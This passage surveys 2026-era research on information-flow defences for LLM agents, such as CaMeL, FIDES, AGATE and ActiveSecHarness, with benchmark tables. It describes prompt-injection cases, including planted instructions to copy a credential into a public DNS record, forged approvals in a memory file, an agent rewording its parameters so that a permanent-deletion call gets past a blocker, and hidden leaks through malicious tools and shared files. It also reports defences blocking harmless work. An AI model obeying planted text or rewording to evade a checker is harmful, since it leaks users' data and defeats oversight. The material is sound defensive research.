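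A more common problem is label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until the agent can do very little. Once the assistant has read the stranger's email, it can't even send the summary the user asked for. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep without a language model, using tasks of 20 tool calls shared among agents. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls under a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when data went through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly. Adding agents or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced label creep, but no arrangement reliably prevented it.

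People can approve exceptions, but they get tired of reading frequent requests, which is an old problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) mentions work on reducing how many approvals an agent needs.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 reduce label creep by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Both are meant for an honest user whose agent reads material that an attacker has altered.

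Edoardo Debenedetti and others developed CaMeL. In this design, one model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any tool output. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. A sentence planted in that text can corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL also labels the values and checks the labels before each tool call.

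*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL on 105 attacks in a simulated Slack workspace from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. None succeeded, even with the policy checks switched off. This is good evidence for fixing the plan in advance, but the test was too easy to show what the labels add.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) created harder cases. The attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, another defence, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the set may have contained only 40 cases, and only one attack may have succeeded against CaMeL.

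CaMeL can also be slow. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks that contained attacks, *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller difference in how much text GPT-4o handled, with the median task taking 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output under CaMeL.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, to send a manager a summary of recent emails, the planner calls an isolated model to summarise the variable's contents, then passes the result to the messaging tool without reading it. An email from a stranger might corrupt the summary, but it cannot change who receives it.

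Some tasks require the planner to receive information from the mail, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's reply to yes or no, which leaves an attacker at most one bit of influence over the plan at that point.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, in four simulated settings. The table gives the number of successful attacks, excluding those the benchmark wrongly counted, and the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack. All results are for GPT-4o.

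| Planner | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with rules | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The rules stopped every attack with either planner. FIDES completed more legitimate work under those rules than the basic planner did, but its average completion rate across the four settings was still only 50%, compared with 84% for the unprotected planner. Some of this loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's average lead over the basic planner with rules grew from about 8 to 16 percentage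 points.

Costa and colleagues had not optimised FIDES for speed, and they note that its extra model calls add delay. Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature.

### AGATE and the origin of an approval

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) considers two attackers. One plants text in material the agent reads. The other is the user, in a company where somebody else decides what the agent may do. In one example, maintenance instructions tell the agent to copy a server credential, described as a "deployment check" value, from a file into a public DNS record, which is part of the internet's address system.

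AGATE, which appeared in September, checks whether somebody with authority approved an agent's action and where the data in it came from. It accepts approvals only from the operator's settings or the software that runs the agent, so a claim in a file that the user approved all refunds has no effect. Each approval applies to an exact set of parameters and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. To trace data, AGATE stores fingerprints of short passages the agent has read and looks for them in outgoing calls.

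The test material includes 153 records of attack chains, but the study does not measure what share of attacks AGATE stops. The agent made the targeted type of call in all 12 business scenarios on a system where AGATE could only record events, but in only two on a system where AGATE could block them. This difference cannot be attributed to AGATE, because the instruction carrying the scenario's content reached the agent only on the first system.

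In one failure, an agent whose memory file contained a forged approval was cleaning up a mailbox. AGATE refused one call because its content matched a recorded source. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call to a simulated permanent-deletion tool went through. Matching copied text is a weak way to trace data through a language model, because these models are good at rewording text.

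Matching also interferes with ordinary work. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE refused at least one call. Five of the eight refusals involved legitimate reuse of a file's content, two were mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied the rules. The agent may still have finished some of these tasks another way. Zhang and colleagues timed the reconstruction of past events but did not measure the delay that AGATE adds to a running agent.

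### A separate copy of the tool for each destination

A label on a tool's output is reliable only if the tool behaves as expected. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that come from a legitimate publisher, carry a valid signature and do their advertised job, but contain hidden malicious code.

The main example is a tool that sends scanned documents to an outside service to be converted to text. The tool keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and later adds it to a request about an invoice. The service is approved to receive invoices but not salaries. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the files and destinations a tool can use, blocked a direct transfer to an unapproved address in all three trials. It missed the hidden salary sheet in all three because the request went to an approved address.

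The design from Aun and colleagues, published in November, controls what data each running copy of a tool can access. For every call, the system starts fresh copies from a version that has never held user data. Each copy gets only the data that its destination may receive, and the system deletes the copy afterwards. The hidden code still runs, but the copy that contacts the conversion service has never held the salary sheet.

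The researchers ran 51 attack cases three times each, adding one protection at a time.

| Protection | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 |
| Labels on tools' replies | 108 |
| Limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| New process for every call | 15 |
| Disposable copy that holds all the call's data | 9 |
| Separate copies with only permitted data | 0 |

Every version completed all 99 harmless steps. Under the full design, four ordinary MCP servers gave the same output as before in 780 calls, except for the time reported by a clock. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

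The malicious tool is a defective component, so these attacks are not pure interaction vulnerabilities. But the design should also limit the harm from an honest tool that mixes up data from different calls. The design's main gap is remote servers, which the user's computer cannot copy. With these servers, the system has to assume that a reply may contain anything the server was ever allowed to receive, which can block legitimate work. The design also does not stop harmful requests that carry no secret, such as a command to delete a file.

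### Labels that follow files between coding agents

Two agents can pass data to each other through a shared file without exchanging a message. In one test in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026), the first agent reads a secret and writes an encoded version to a notes file. The second reads the notes and sends them to an approved website. The rules for the task allow each call.

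Their November design, ActiveSecHarness, protects coding agents from planted instructions in material such as bug reports. A fixed program checks every tool call and records labels for files as well as agents. The notes file inherits the "sensitive" label from the first agent and passes it to the second, so the second agent cannot send anything out.

The program blocked 124 of 132 attack calls (93.9%) and none of 120 harmless ones. After the researchers added five rules for attacks it had missed, it blocked all 132, but this was not an independent test. The typical check took about 32 microseconds. A small language model used as a judge also blocked every attack, but it blocked 118 of the 120 harmless calls as well.

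A second experiment used 12 attack chains and 12 harmless workflows, each with five steps.

| Method | Attack chains blocked | Harmless workflows blocked | Median time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each call separately | 8 | 0 | 12 microseconds |
| Lock the agent after it reads anything untrusted or sensitive | 12 | 10 | 286 microseconds |
| Two-part labels that follow files | 12 | 0 | 267 microseconds |

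This is the most direct comparison of the three approaches, but only two of the four chains that the separate checks missed clearly required tracking across steps. The other two hid dangerous content inside a single file or archive, where better inspection of one call could have found it. Hegelich and colleagues also wrote the cases themselves and ran them as prepared calls, with no live agent choosing the actions.

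The harmless workflows succeed partly because the design relaxes the label on a bug report once an agent has summarised it. The agent can then edit code and run tests that have no network access. A planted instruction that survived the summary could therefore lead the agent to damage the code, but not to send anything out.

### Rules for whole sessions and sets of skills

Instead of labelling every item, a company can apply one rule to the whole session. A session that has both taken in untrusted text and read private data is not allowed to communicate with the outside world. The reason for this approach, according to Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, is that a prompt injection can make an agent do anything the agent can do for its user.

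The rule stops the theft from the mail assistant. It would also have stopped the payslip leak, but only by making the payroll agent useless, since its job needs all three ingredients. The company could keep the agent by removing one of them, for example by accepting questions only from logged-in employees.

Three kinds of attack get past the rule:

- **Harm that needs fewer ingredients.** A stranger's email can tell an agent to delete files, which requires neither private data nor an outgoing message.
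- **Several sessions.** One session can leave private data in a file for another to send. *SPA* (2026) extends label tracking to agents that persist from one request to the next.
- **Hidden ways out.** In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded an image, so a list of tools that "send messages" would have missed it.

Another option is to check the whole set of skills whenever a user installs a new one. This takes little work, since adding an eleventh skill creates only ten new pairs. If the scanner flagged pairs at the same rate as in the skill-pair study, the user would see about two warnings, most of them false. A stricter scanner would raise fewer false alarms but could miss more real combinations. Neither scanner would catch a skill that changed after installation. As earlier examples showed, checking pairs also misses dangers that need three skills, and the check has to include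 the agent's general tools.

### The mediator is a component too

Each of these defences adds a component that can interact badly with the others. Earlier experiments showed that filters meant to protect training data can leak it. Aun and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with CaMeL. A tool received a private email in one call and repeated the text in its reply to the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply as public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the agent from sending the email directly. CaMeL followed its rules, and the leak was possible only because the set-up wrongly listed the tool as having no side effects.

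Aun and colleagues also found a leak in an alternative version of their design, which creates a copy for a destination only when the tool tries to contact it. Whether the destination receives anything can then depend on secret data. In a test, a malicious tool used this to reveal a 64-bit secret in 64 calls. Creating copies for all declared destinations in advance reduced the leak to zero.

Protected agents may also need rules for communicating with each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares a system in which each agent runs CaMeL separately with one that also restricts what the agents send each other.

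The best reply to this objection is that a small mediator, unlike a model, can be completely specified. The core of the prototype by Aun and colleagues has 999 lines of code. They prove that, under stated assumptions, no code in the tool can make what a destination receives depend on the contents of data it is not allowed to see. Researchers could find the leak in the alternative version by reasoning about the design, before running it. Nobody can reason in advance about every sentence that might change what a language model does.

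The proof assumes that the operating system, the mediator and the labels are correct, and it leaves out leaks through timing. The researchers tested whether their code matches the proof but did not prove that it does. The argument also gets weaker as a mediator grows. The checking program in ActiveSecHarness inspects archives, executable files, passwords, network addresses and command options, and each check needs its own specification.

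AGATE shows that a predictable mediator can still enforce an inadequate rule. It makes its decisions without a language model, yet rewritten parameters got past it. A mediator leaves assessors fewer things to verify, such as who can write to each source, who may read each file and which tools send data out. For the mail assistant, if one of these were recorded wrongly, the stranger could still get the file even though the mediator worked as specified.
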